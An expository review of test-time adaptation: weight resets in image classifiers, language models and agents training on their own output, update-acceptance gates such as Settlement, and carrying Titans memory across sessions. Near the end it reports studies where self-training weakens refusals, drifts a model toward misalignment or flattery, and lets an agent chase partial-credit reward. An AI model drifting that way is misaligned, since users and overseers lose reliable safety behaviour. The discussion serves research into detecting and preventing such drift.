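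At that rate, each weight returns to its starting value once every 1,000 updates on average, as often as under RDumb, but the weights return at different times. If the choice is independent each time, about 37% of the weights (0.999^1,000) have gone 1,000 updates without being restored, and about 0.7% have gone 5,000. The network therefore never returns entirely to its starting point, and restored weights are mixed with ones that have drifted. This may be one reason why CoTTA scored 7.7% on the medium level and RDumb 38.9%. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two methods also use different losses and CoTTA's learning rate was 40 times as high.

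EATA restores nothing outright. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), which introduced it, adds a penalty to the loss that can be written as

β Σ ω(i) (θ(i) − θ0(i))²

where θ(i) is an updatable weight, θ0(i) its starting value, ω(i) its importance for the original task and β the overall strength. According to *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), a later paper on the method, the importances need computing only once, before adaptation begins. The operator takes some pictures of the original kind, lets the model label them, and calculates the Fisher information, which is high for weights whose changes would strongly affect those predictions.

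Like a spring, the penalty pulls a weight back harder the further it moves from its starting value. If the entropy loss pushes the weight with a constant slope g, the weight stops at a distance of g/(2βω), so more important weights move less. The penalty limits drift, but a persistent error in one direction keeps the weight displaced for as long as the error lasts.

On a ResNet-50, EATA scored 35.4% on the medium level, while ETA, which lacks the penalty, scored 1.1%. But the penalty also slowed useful adaptation. EATA scored 2 points lower than ETA on the older benchmark, which ended before ETA could collapse. The penalty's effect on the hard level is less certain. Press and colleagues measured 8.7% for EATA there, but Lim and colleagues reran it and got 0.8%, below the 1.3% of their unadapted model.

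### Resets that respond to the stream or the model

The operator can reset when the input changes instead of on a fixed schedule. In *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation*, Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) pass every batch through a second, unadapted copy of the network. They record the mean and spread of the signals in its last block and compare them with a running average from earlier batches. If the difference jumps to more than 15 standard deviations above its recent level, they assume conditions have changed and restore the adapting model's starting weights.

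On a stream of 15 kinds of damage to small images, Tent's average error without resets was 68.4%, and its error on the last kind was 96.9%. With the detector, the average error fell to 31.6%, nearly as low as the 31.3% Tent reached when the researchers signaled every change. On ImageNet-C, the detector reduced the error from 69.5% to 60.1%, compared with 59.9% when every change was signaled.

These streams changed abruptly and had only 10,000 pictures of each kind of damage. Slow changes would be harder to detect. The detector measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 is half the squared distance between their means. A sudden shift of 1 gives a divergence of 0.5. If the same shift arrives in ten steps of 0.1 and the running average keeps up, each step gives only 0.005, which may not stand out from ordinary variation.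 Long periods of constant conditions are also a risk, because errors build up in the model with no change to trigger a reset. Niloy and colleagues got a lower error than EATA or CoTTA when the severity of each kind of damage rose and fell by whole levels, but they did not test on any stream as long as CCC.

Lim and colleagues watch the model's predictions instead of the input. Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), averages the model's raw scores over a batch, turns the averages into class probabilities p(c), and calculates the concentration

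C = Σ p(c) log p(c)

which is the entropy with its sign reversed. With 1,000 classes, C is −6.9 if the model uses all of them equally, −2.3 if it divides its predictions equally among ten, and 0 if it always names the same one. ASR resets when C rises above its own running average. Each reset puts the running average back to a high value, which gives the model time to adapt before another reset can occur.

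How far C exceeds the average determines how much of the network ASR restores. ASR starts with the layers nearest the output because earlier research found that wrong labels corrupt those first. If the rule calls for restoring half of a network with 15 adjustable layers, ASR restores the last eight. Another loss term pulls the weights that mattered most in earlier conditions towards an average of their past values, which recovers part of what the reset erased.

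The benefit of keeping some layers is clearest when conditions recur. Lim and colleagues cycled a ResNet-50 through the same four kinds of damage 20 times. Their base method, ROID, mixes some of the starting weights back into the model as it adapts. Between the first and last cycles, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 38.0% with ROID alone, and from 35.7% to 43.0% with ASR added. With a full reset every 1,000 updates, accuracy barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.8%, because the model kept losing what it had learned.

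ASR also did well on CCC's hard level, where ROID alone scored 12.5%, ROID with a reset every 1,000 updates 15.4%, and ROID with ASR 22.2%. Both of its main ideas seem to matter. In tests that removed one component at a time, with a single run per level, the complete method scored 21.4% on the hard level, compared with 17.2% with resets at fixed intervals of 20,000 updates and 16.0% when every reset restored all the layers.

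In another hard run, the group randomly varied how long each kind of damage lasted. Resetting every 1,000 updates scored 16.0%, slightly worse than ROID alone at 16.5%, while ASR scored 21.6%. One reason for caution is that the group tuned ASR's settings on a small part of a reserved run from the hard level, where ASR gains most.

### When the starting model is poor

A reset protects a model only if the starting weights are worth returning to. Immediately after a reset, the model predicts as badly as the unadapted model does, and its next updates come from those predictions. If most of them are wrong, lowering their entropy may increase the error. When Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. If a model does improve from such a start, it may not regain that improvement after a reset.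 ASR's trigger may also become unreliable, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that C is hard to estimate when the model's labels are almost random.

Press and colleagues' results already included one such case. On the hard level, a Swin transformer, another vision transformer, scored 9.3% without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb, so regular resets didn't keep it above its baseline.

*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that every method with resets did worse than ROID without resets on CCC's hard level with ViT-B/16. Lim and colleagues had found the opposite with the same type of network on the same level. The table gives both sets of accuracies in per cent.

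| Method | Lim and colleagues | *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 14.8 | 13.4 |
| ROID, no resets | 14.3 | 24.0 |
| ROID, reset every 1,000 updates | 25.7 | 23.5 |
| ROID with ASR | 28.1 | 16.0 |
| ETA with ASR | 24.5 | 19.9 |

Run length may explain part of the disagreement. The runs in the second column had only 50,000 pictures each, whereas Lim and colleagues plot runs of up to 110,000 batches. ROID may not have had time to collapse in the short runs, as ETA did not on the older benchmark. In the longer runs, ROID ended slightly below the unadapted model. At the stated batch size of 64, 50,000 pictures make only 782 updates, so a reset scheduled every 1,000 updates would never happen. One trace in the paper covers 3,128 batches, enough for three resets. The row for fixed resets therefore provides little evidence about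 regular resetting.

Run length doesn't explain why ASR did so much worse in the short runs. The newer study also used different data, a stored copy of the benchmark that gave errors about 7 points higher for ResNet-50 on the hard level. Errors also varied widely, from 58% to 100% across nine runs. The 7.2-point gap between ROID and the study's own method with resets is not statistically reliable, according to the paper (p = 0.052). The failure is plausible but needs confirmation on full-length runs.

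A further test in the same study gives some support to the idea that resets do harm by returning to a poor starting model. The test blocked ASR's resets whenever the unadapted model's reliability was below a threshold. Reliability was measured as 1 minus the normalized entropy of the model's predictions, so 1 means complete confidence and 0 means that all classes are equally likely. On the hard level with ViT-B/16, the study's own method scored 16.4% with a threshold of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.4, which blocks more resets, it scored 23.6%, almost the same as ROID without resets.

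But a poor starting model can't be the whole explanation. The unadapted ResNet-50 was only 1.3% accurate on the hard level, far below the transformer, yet ASR raised ROID's accuracy with that network from 13.9% to 15.4%. The paper suggests that attention layers or the transformer's type of normalisation may respond badly to sudden restoration, but it did not test either possibility.

The study's method, RMemSafe, uses the same reliability measure to weaken a penalty that pulls the model towards its starting weights. On the hard level with ResNet-50, reliability averaged 0.26, which made the pull about 3.8 times weaker. Across the three levels, RMemSafe with ASR was 1.05 points more accurate than ROID with ASR on that network. Almost all of this gain came from other additions, mainly combining each prediction with one for the mirrored image. The parts that depend on reliability contributed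 about 0.04 points.

Entropy also can't identify a starting model that is confident and wrong. Scrambling the class labels in the unadapted model's predictions changed neither its confidence nor its reliability score. With the scrambled labels, RMemSafe did 1.1 points worse on ViT-B/16 than ROID with ASR, which has no reliability check.

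## What happens when a language model learns from its own output?

A language model that trains on text it has generated supplies the whole training example, whereas an image classifier that adapts during use guesses the labels but still gets its pictures from a camera. Each update to the language model changes the next passage it writes, which it then trains on too. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) followed this loop over more generated text than the developers of TTT-E2E had tested, and tried to find which part of it makes training unstable. Their preprint, *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, came out of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in October 2026.

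### Keeping or discarding each update

Most of the experiments use TTT-E2E, which takes a gradient step on some of its last layers after every chunk of text. In each run, the model first learns as usual from 8,192 tokens of a human-written book, then writes 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens each. In the Closed Loop condition, it keeps the update from every chunk it writes. In the Writes Off condition, it discards those updates but can still attend to its own recent text. Luo and colleagues pause the run at 15 points to measure the loss on a later passage of the same book, then restore the weights and attention state so that the test doesn't affect the rest of the run. Including the test passages, each stream is 131,072 (128K) tokens long.

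The main measure is the change in loss from the first test to the last under Closed Loop, minus the same change under Writes Off:

H = [L(closed, last) − L(closed, first)] − [L(off, last) − L(off, first)]

The 125-million-parameter model's loss rose from 3.35 to 6.39 nats when it kept its updates and to 3.38 when it discarded them, so H is 3.01. The last column of the table below converts H into the factor by which the model's typical probability for the correct next token falls.

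| Model | H (nats) | Probability of the correct token divided by |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E, 125 million parameters | 3.01 | 20 |
| TTT-E2E, 760 million | 6.00 | 400 |
| TTT-E2E, 3 billion | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, higher learning rate | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, learning rate ten times lower | 0.03 (could be zero) | 1.0 |

The three TTT-E2E results use the same six books and five random seeds. They don't show whether larger models are less affected, because the 760-million and 3-billion models also had different training histories. The failure also occurred in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary released model, when the group used the standard optimiser Adam to update four of its existing matrices, so it doesn't depend on TTT-E2E's special training.

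The harm builds up slowly. The two conditions stay close together for about the first 8,000 generated tokens, so a test of that length would have missed it. The update rule itself is not faulty, since it improves both models on human-written text. Keeping the updates lowered the 125-million-parameter model's loss by 0.034 nats on eleven human-written books. Qwen3-4B's loss fell by 0.17 nats on human text, at the same learning rate that damaged the model when it learned from its own output.

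The Qwen3-4B result needs careful interpretation because the loop began from poor text. Even with its updates discarded, the model's output was about 83% repetitive by a measure based on four-token sequences. The lower learning rate kept 0.14 of the 0.17 nats of benefit with no measurable harm, but it may only postpone the harm, which took many updates to appear in TTT-E2E.

All of this comes from one preprint, whose language experiments stop at 4 billion parameters. No independent group appears to have replicated them. *ReSAIL* (2026) provides the nearest related evidence. It reports that an agent trained repeatedly on its own behaviour does not reliably keep improving, but its training happens between rounds of deployment, not within a single stream.

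### Where the damage comes from

A model with only two words to choose from shows why learning from one's own samples narrows the output. Let the first word have probability p, and let z be its score relative to the second. Training on the first word raises z by η(1 − p), and training on the second lowers it by ηp. Since the model produces the first word with probability p, the average change is

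p · η(1 − p) − (1 − p) · ηp = 0

When a model trains on its own samples, the average update is zero, but each individual update still changes the model. Starting from p = 0.5 with a learning rate of η = 1, one step moves p to either 0.62 or 0.38, and the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.66 nats in both cases. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) derives the general result that sampling noise can lower the expected entropy even when the average update is zero.

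Common sampling methods push a model further toward words it already favours. Luo and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. In the two-word model, once the first word's probability reaches 0.95, the second never appears again and every later update favours the first. When the group sampled from all tokens instead, the 125-million-parameter model's gap at the end of the stream was 1.45 nats rather than 3.01. However, the loss was by that point rising faster than under any other setting they tried, so the change had delayed the failure without preventing it.

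The group then ran a control called Fixed Generation, in which a frozen copy of the model at W0 writes all the text and a second copy learns from it. The second copy still trains on 105 chunks of machine-written text, but its updates can't affect the text it trains on next. This removed 98.3% of the harm at 125 million parameters and 98.8% at 760 million, leaving 0.05 and 0.07 nats. The group did not run this control at 3 billion. Over 105 chunks, then, training on synthetic text did little harm by itself, and most of the harm came from the updates' effect on later training text.

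Fixed Generation also changes the text, which stays varied. In a Closed Loop run, 99% of the text is repetitive by the end. To hold the text constant, Luo and colleagues recorded degraded streams and fed them to models that had adapted to other books. With 125 million parameters, a model that only read a recording ended 1.61 nats above its control. A model that read the same recording and kept the updates ended 3.87 nats above, so keeping them added a further 2.27 nats. With 3 billion parameters, the further increase was 0.19 nats, or 0.15 without the book that contributed most.

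The recordings show that bad text does harm through both the attention record and the weights, so resetting the weights alone removes only part of the harm.

To isolate the effect of single updates, the group made two copies of the model just before a generated chunk, ran both on the chunk, and kept the update in only one. After a Closed Loop history, keeping the update lowered the loss on the chunk by 0.035 nats but raised it on the next human-written passage by 0.038. After a Writes Off history, it raised the loss on human text by only 0.005 nats. The increase on human text also grew within the loop, from 0.006 nats at the first generated chunk to 0.113 at the 97th. Lower loss on the training text, which is all the update rule measures, therefore did not show whether the model had improved.

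A small update on generated text raises the loss on a human passage when the gradients on the two texts point in opposing directions. If g(x) is the gradient on the generated chunk and g(q) the gradient on the human passage, a small step −ηg(x) changes the loss on the passage by about −η g(q)·g(x). In the experiments, this first-order prediction ranked updates by their measured harm fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.79. The calculation requires the human passage, so an operator who has none can't use it to predict harm.

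### Distance from the starting weights

In a separate set of runs with the 125-million-parameter model on eight books, Luo and colleagues tested whether an operator could catch the problem by monitoring how far the weights had drifted from W0. They measured drift as the size of the change in the fast weights divided by the size of W0.

| Policy | Drift from W0 | Final loss on human text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
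| Writes Off | 0.0050 | 3.68 |
| Closed Loop | 0.0086 | 6.51 |
| Fixed Generation | 0.0139 | 3.75 |
| Learning from human text | 0.0176 | 3.32 |

The weights moved furthest in the model that predicted best. Closed Loop moved them about half as far and nearly doubled the loss. An alarm set at a drift of 0.01 would have stopped both harmless policies but not the harmful one. In the image experiments with RDumb, the size of the weights gave a late warning of collapse, and here the distance they moved doesn't even rank the policies by harm. Any penalty that treats all movement away from W0 as equally bad has the same problem, because it would most restrain useful learning from human text.

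Average loss can be misleading as well. In another test, the group replayed passages from 24 generated streams to fresh models and measured the loss added by keeping the updates. Between the first and last positions in the stream, the mean added loss rose from 0.04 to 0.75 nats, while the median fell from 0.04 to 0.006. Every value above 0.5 nats came from four streams, and once a stream exceeded that level, it stayed above it at every later position sampled. If one stream in six exceeds that level, a developer who tests five streams has a 40% chance of seeing none that do.

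### What resets and human text can do

Resetting the fast weights every eight chunks cut the final gap from 3.01 to 0.17 nats, a 94% reduction, while resetting every 32 chunks still left a gap of 1.92 nats. Both intervals are far shorter than the 1,000 updates that worked well for RDumb's image classifiers. On human-written streams, resetting every eight chunks kept only 44% of the benefit of learning, or 0.038 of 0.085 nats. The resets left the attention record intact, and the attention window is also eight chunks long, so after a reset the model could still attend to text generated with the altered weights. This may account for part of the remaining 0.17 nats.

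Shrinking updates to one sixteenth of their normal size similarly reduced both the harm, by about two thirds, and the benefit from human text, by a little over half. A penalty on repeated tokens cut the gap to 0.88 nats and almost stopped the loss from rising, but it changes everything the model writes and doesn't separate useful updates from harmful ones.

Human text helps more if it arrives often enough. The group replaced some of the 105 generated chunks with human-written ones and kept every update. The comparison required longer books, where the harm without any replacement was 1.19 nats.

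| Human chunks among the 105 | Arrangement | Longest run of generated chunks | H (nats) | Share of the original harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 105 | 1.19 | 100% |
| 5 | evenly spaced | 17 | 1.03 | 87% |
| 33 | in bursts | 12 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 11 | evenly spaced | 8 | 0.44 | 37% |
| 21 | evenly spaced | 4 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 33 | evenly spaced | 3 | 0.07 | 6% |

In the table, the harm falls with each reduction in the longest run of generated text. The amount of human text is a much weaker predictor, since 33 chunks in bursts helped less than 11 spread out. An agent that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and code between messages from its user would be in the dangerous part of the table, even if the user later pastes in a whole book. The exact threshold will differ between models, and regular human text won't always prevent the harm. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs mathematical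 cases in which performance collapses quickly as successive models are trained, even though the real data stay in the training set.

The spacing result also helps explain why an older method appears to contradict the study. Wang, DM and Cai (2024), in *With Greater Text Comes Greater Necessity*, trained a temporary adapter on text the model had already produced and deleted it when the document was finished. In their test on novels, the adapter learned from human-written books, so the improvement there doesn't show what happens when a model learns from its own output. Their translation test did use the model's own output. On Chinese web novels translated into English, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 12.4 to 19.0. But a translator receives new human writing with every segment, and each segment had only about 512 tokens in the two languages combined,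 so the model never wrote for long without fresh input.

### Checking an update before keeping it

Luo and colleagues propose a rule called Settlement, which treats each update as a candidate and tests it on text that did not produce it. Let W be the current fast weights, δ the proposed change and q an independent human-written passage. The method computes

A = L(q; W) − L(q; W + δ)

and keeps the change only if A is zero or more, that is, if the updated model predicts q at least as well. For q it takes the next human-written passage to arrive, or text saved from earlier if none comes.

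On generated streams, Settlement accepted 22 of 936 candidate updates at 125 million parameters and 18 of 312 at 760 million. The smaller model finished with a loss 0.07 nats higher than under Writes Off and the larger model with a loss 0.02 nats lower, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. On a stream of entirely human text, Settlement accepted 89 of 113 candidates, so it does not reject updates indiscriminately. It lowered the loss on that stream by 0.053 nats compared with rejecting every update, slightly more than the 0.045 nats from accepting them all.

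Several waiting candidates can each reduce the loss on their own but increase it when added together. Suppose the loss on q is (W − 1)², W is 0, and three candidates would each add 1 to W. Tested separately, each one reduces the loss from 1 to 0. Added together, they take W to 3 and the loss to 4. Settlement avoids this by testing each candidate on top of those it has already accepted, so it would accept the first and reject the other two. When the group tested candidates separately and then combined them, all 113 human-text updates passed, but the combined model was 1.09 nats worse than one that had never learned.

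On generated text, Settlement did no better than Writes Off, which needs no testing. An operator who knows which passages are the model's own can update the model only on the others. The study calls this Source Masking, and with correct labels its loss was slightly lower than Settlement's, at 3.807 against 3.820 nats. Settlement's testing helps when the labels are unreliable. With 39% of them wrong, Source Masking's loss rose to 3.858, while Settlement's was 3.822. With every label reversed, the losses were 4.254 for Source Masking and 3.824 for Settlement. At an error rate of 21%, the difference between the two was too small to be reliable.

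The result with reversed labels is surprising, because Settlement uses the same labels to find its human-written test passages. Text saved from the start of the stream may have compensated for the wrong labels, but until the result is explained, the method shouldn't be relied on under such conditions. A 39% label error rate would also be extreme for a service that logs its own output. It is more plausible where people paste in text that another model wrote.

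### Agents that learn from their own actions

Source labels can't help when an agent learns only from its own actions, because every update has the same label. Luo and colleagues tested this case in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. They trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-4B on the model's own actions over 900 shopping tasks, then scored the model on 150 goals. Every 25 tasks, settlement compared the candidate with the current model and kept the candidate only if its average reward on ten validation tasks was higher.

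| Policy | Mean reward | Exact success | Blocks of updates kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes Off | 0.331 | 16.0% | 0 |
| Closed Loop | 0.436 | 10.5% | 180 of 180 |
| Fixed Generation | 0.372 | 18.0% | 180 of 180 |
| Settlement | 0.382 | 18.5% | 10 of 180 |

Settlement led Writes Off by about four goals out of 150. Fixed Generation did almost as well as Settlement without checking anything, which again suggests that the feedback loop is the main cause of harm. The validation tasks and the final goals came from the same pool, and the software did not prevent overlap, so Settlement's result may be somewhat inflated.

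Closed Loop had the highest reward and the lowest rate of exact success. It seems to have learned to make purchases that earned partial credit. Such a change could pass a check based on mean reward, so the choice of check is as important as having one.

The failures were more severe in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, where the group used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model. At each of two update sizes, two of the three Closed Loop runs completed none of the 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms. Settlement completed 88% to 94% of them, compared with an average of 87% for Writes Off. It kept 12 of 36 blocks at one update size and 7 of 36 at the other. Three runs per condition are too few to show that Settlement is better than not learning.

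It can also take a lot of compute. For each decision, the current model and the candidate both had to attempt the same 20 validation tasks. A run had 12 decisions, so it needed up to 480 validation attempts to supervise learning on 274 tasks.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, take a cheaper approach, called agentic test-time training (aTTT), which needs no outside evidence. A LoRA adapter learns every five steps from the agent's recent actions, from what the environment returned, or from a summary, and the operator resets it after each task. The method gives less weight to text on which the adapter has already trained. If f is the highest number of times that any three-token phrase containing a token has appeared in earlier updates, that token's weight in the loss is

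w = max(0.05, 1/(1 + f))

A phrase that has appeared three times therefore gets a quarter of the full weight, while a new object name in the same sentence can still get full weight. On ALFWorld, training on the agent's own words raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate from 50.7% to 53.1% without the weighting and to 55.7% with it. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, aTTT raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score from 57.8% to 62.7%. The overall gains are larger than the variation between runs, but the 2.6-point gain from the weighting on ALFWorld is only about as large as its standard error.

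Even the unweighted updates helped a little in Wang and colleagues' study, whereas two in three Closed Loop runs in the KAUST study failed completely on the same game. Much of the difference is probably due to how long the updates last. Wang and colleagues reset the weights after each task, which lasts at most 50 steps and allows about ten updates. In the KAUST study, the weights carried over across 274 tasks. Luo and colleagues also tried a form of repetition weighting on their long text streams, but 54% of the damage remained. Avoiding repeated text appears to be enough for a short episode but not for a long one.

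The short episodes already showed signs of trouble. On tasks that the agent failed, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its output probabilities and the original model's rose above 2 with unweighted training but stayed below 0.5 with aTTT. This divergence measures a change in behaviour, so it may be a better warning than distance between weights, but it also rises when a model learns something useful.

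A robot can get independent evidence simply by waiting. Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *VANE*, adapt a small set of learned prompt vectors that steer a robot's control model. When the model's attention shifts sharply, often because the gripper has touched something, the method tries an update on a copy while the old version continues to control the robot. Both versions then predict features of later camera images. After four such comparisons, the method keeps the update only if three conditions hold:

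- The prediction error in the parts of the image that held the model's attention has fallen on average.
- The error over the whole image has not risen.
- More than half of the comparisons favour the new version.

In simulation with a WidowX robot arm, VANE accepted 19.4% of the proposed updates and succeeded at 69.0% of tasks. Accepting every proposal gave 67.3%, no better than the 67.5% of the model without adaptation, so the gain came from the selection. On a second simulated robot, three configurations did slightly better than no adaptation and one did slightly worse. Ji and colleagues do not let the candidate control the robot during the test, because a candidate in control could influence the images used to judge it, for example by moving the arm to where little happens and prediction is easy.

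### Is there independent evidence, and does it measure the right thing?

A language model has no equally reliable source of fresh observations. Users' messages, retrieved documents and tool output can provide some, but an agent working alone overnight may see few of them, and its own actions shape much of what the tools return. Settlement can use saved text instead, but then it tests hundreds of candidates on the same few passages. *SoftModel* (2026), which uses a similar gate, warns that after enough attempts on a small held-out set, some candidate will pass by chance.

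The ALFWorld numbers illustrate how easily this could happen. Suppose that the current model and the candidate both complete 85% of tasks and that their results are independent. The candidate then completes more of the 20 validation tasks about 41% of the time, although it is no better. The true figure should be lower because both attempt the same tasks and their results will tend to agree, but a strict comparison on 20 tasks remains a weak filter. Using more tasks would make it stronger but take more computation, while requiring a margin of improvement would also help but reduce the number of accepted updates.

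Evidence also has to come from someone the operator trusts. *SoftModel* points out that a gate guarantees nothing if the held-out data are corrupt. If a user's messages serve as the test passages, a user who wants to steer the model controls both what it learns and how it is tested. The evidence has to be broad as well, but in the main KAUST runs the test passages came from the same book as the opening text.

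A larger gap is that how well a model predicts human text doesn't measure its values. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* reports weakened refusals in several open models, even after training on only ordinary prompts. Such an update could easily lower the loss on a novel and pass Settlement's test.

Studies disagree on whether self-training by itself shifts a model's values. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model can gradually become misaligned through harmless-looking training in which it repeatedly learns to match what it would have written with extra information in its prompt. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) is about a related problem, growing bias in models trained on synthetic text. But *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeatedly training a model on its own outputs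 usually left its traits unchanged or weakened them. When a trait did grow, the text tended to collapse into repetitive fragments, and changing the random seed generally removed the effect.

If a model's text usually collapses as its traits grow, a prediction test would catch many of the bad cases, because a model that writes fragments is also likely to predict human prose badly. But the same paper warns that traits can easily grow when a provider repeatedly trains on user feedback that rewards them. A model that becomes slightly more flattering with each round of such training might still predict novels well and pass the test.

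An operator could add a second condition to the gate, such as a fixed set of requests that the updated model must still refuse, much as VANE requires a candidate to pass on two kinds of error at once. That set would need to be large, secret and regularly replaced, or candidates would eventually pass it by luck too. Luo and colleagues did not try this, and their gates tested prediction loss, shopping reward and completed household tasks.

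## What changes when a memory module is carried into the next session?

An assistant that learns about its user needs updates that last from one day to the next, and some networks have a component that seems designed for this. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) calls its component a neural long-term memory. The paper's experiments only required this memory to last until the end of one input, so an operator who wants to keep it longer has to design how it persists.

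### How the memory in Titans works

The memory is a small multilayer perceptron whose weights W change as text arrives. Like a TTT layer, it takes gradient steps to get better at predicting values from keys, but Titans adds momentum and decay:

S(t) = μ(t) S(t−1) − η(t) ∇ℓ(W(t−1); x(t))

W(t) = (1 − α(t)) W(t−1) + S(t)

Behrouz and colleagues treat the gradient as a measure of surprise because it is large when the memory predicts badly. The momentum S lets the memory keep storing what follows a surprising passage, even after the gradients become small. The decay term α, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks what the memory already holds. All three rates depend on the current token, so the network learns in training when to write and when to forget.

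The network reads the memory by running it on a query and using the output, which leaves the weights unchanged. The variant that did best on very long texts splits the text into segments. For each new segment, it queries the memory as the earlier segments left it, applies attention to the retrieved vectors together with the segment, and writes the result into the memory. Attention also receives a few vectors that the paper calls persistent memory. Training sets these vectors and they stay fixed during use, so they contain nothing from the user.

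### "Long-term" means long within one sequence

Behrouz and colleagues trained models of up to 760 million parameters on sequences of 4,000 tokens and then tested them on much longer ones. In one retrieval test at 16,000 tokens, the segment-based variant found the hidden item 95.2% of the time, while a network with TTT layers never did. They also report results on inputs of more than two million tokens. In all these tests, the hidden item and the question about it belong to the same input, so the memory doesn't have to persist from one input to the next.

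The main text of *Titans* does not state whether the memory returns to its starting weights between sequences. The paper promised to release code, which could have answered the question. Nine months later, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) reported in *Titans Revisited* that there was still no official implementation, so they had to write their own.

Later papers make a reset per sequence the most likely reading, though none confirms it for the original experiments. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, write that when the context changes, a recurrent network loses the knowledge compressed in its memory, because nothing transfers it to the slower parameters. They also describe learning the memory's initial state during ordinary training, which is mainly useful if every sequence begins from that state. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time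 Language Models*, call fast weights "sequence-specific memory" and mention Titans as a related design. *Decision Titan* (2026) describes the module as passing information between the chunks of one input.

*Nested Learning* introduces Hope, an architecture with a series of memory modules that update at different frequencies. The fast modules adapt quickly and soon forget, while the slow ones retain more, so an operator would need a reset rule for each module. It is less clear how the experiments treated the slower modules, because the remark about losing knowledge when the context changes concerns recurrent memories in general. According to *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the design to images, Hope also has five coupled memories that store content, produce the keys and values, and control the learning rate and retention. Carrying that state over would also carry over how fast the next session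 learns and forgets.

Di Nepi and colleagues ran one of the few tests in which a Titans-style memory keeps learning after training. They trained a network on part of a collection of news articles, then froze everything except the memory and kept updating it. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that it slowly declined. They suggest that the frozen matrices, which produce the keys and values, no longer suited the memory as it changed. Their models were small and guessed only about 5% of masked words correctly in the main comparison, so a full-sized Titans might do better. But the result is no evidence that a memory will improve simply because it isn't reset.

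### What an operator has to add

The operator has to save the memory's state at the end of one session and load it at the start of the next. The saved state should include the momentum S as well as the weights. *Nested Learning* points out that a model which resumes training without its old momentum may be worse at learning new things. But if the momentum is restored, the first updates of the new session still point partly in the direction of the previous session's updates, unless the network sets μ close to zero when the subject changes.

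These states can take up a lot of space. Suppose each of 24 layers has a memory made of two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices. Together they hold about 50 million numbers, which take up 200 megabytes at 32 bits each, and the momentum doubles this to 400 megabytes. A service with a million users would have to store 400 terabytes.

A saved state also works only with the slow weights that produced it. If a new version of the model has different key and query matrices, the same word produces a different query, and the old memory may return nonsense. The operator then has to discard every user's memory or rebuild it by running the stored conversations through the new version.

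Each saved state needs an owner, such as a person, a project or a team. Sessions with the same owner can still conflict if they run at the same time. If someone opens two windows, both load the same state and each changes its own copy. The window that closes last then overwrites the other's changes. Averaging the two copies is unreliable because the average of two networks may not preserve what either has learned. The simplest fix is to let only one session write at a time and make the others read-only.

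Finally, the operator needs a rule for when to write. The Titans memory writes continuously and does not distinguish between a user's words, a pasted web page and the model's answer. Because reading doesn't change the weights, an operator could load a memory in read-only mode for sensitive conversations. The operator could also write to a copy and keep it only if it passes a check on independent text, as in the gates described earlier. Kim and Kothari use disposable copies in training. They ask the model a question on a separate branch and discard the branch, so neither the question nor the answer enters the memory. An operator could test a user's memory in the same way.

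### How old sessions affect new ones

Without a reset, old content stays until new text overwrites it or decay shrinks it. Decay depends on the number of tokens processed, not on elapsed time. If α were constant at 0.001, a session of 300 tokens would shrink the old weights to 74% of their previous values, and a session of 3,000 tokens would shrink them to 5%. A user can therefore return after a month and find the memory unchanged, but pasting in a long report may erase most of it within minutes. In practice α varies with the text, and the network learned to set it on sequences of 4,000 tokens, not on a user's successive sessions.

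Strong decay also differs from a reset. With α = 1, the old weights disappear, but the new weights equal S, which can still contain momentum from earlier text. Decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards the starting weights learned in training.

The final memory also depends on the order of the sessions. In the earlier one-weight example, swapping the two sequences would have changed the final weight from −0.766 to +0.766. Two users who discuss the same things in a different order will therefore end up with different memories. Users often want this. For example, if a client's address changed in March, the model should give the new address.

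Memories don't handle such changes reliably even within one sequence. Kim and Kothari trained models on generated text-adventure worlds in which facts either stay true or change, for example when someone moves a key from the pantry to a bedroom. Questions about these facts came at least 4,096 tokens and 16 changes after the relevant event. On BABILong, a separate test of facts scattered through long texts, a LaCT model trained this way reached 31.1% accuracy, compared with 25.6% for one trained on the same events without the questions. On inputs of about 8,000 tokens, however, its accuracy was only 19.6%. A memory that loses facts over 8,000 tokens is unlikely to keep them over weeks of conversation, though it may still retain a bias in style or subject that nobody can trace to a particular sentence.

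A bad session can do harm long after it ends. Suppose that on Monday a user pastes in a document full of false claims about a drug, then spends the rest of the week asking about tax returns. The tax questions produce mostly different keys, so they overwrite little of Monday's content, and the harm may show only when the user asks about the drug again. In the segment-based variant of Titans, the old content can also affect what the memory stores next, because the memory is updated with the output of attention, whose input includes vectors retrieved from the memory.

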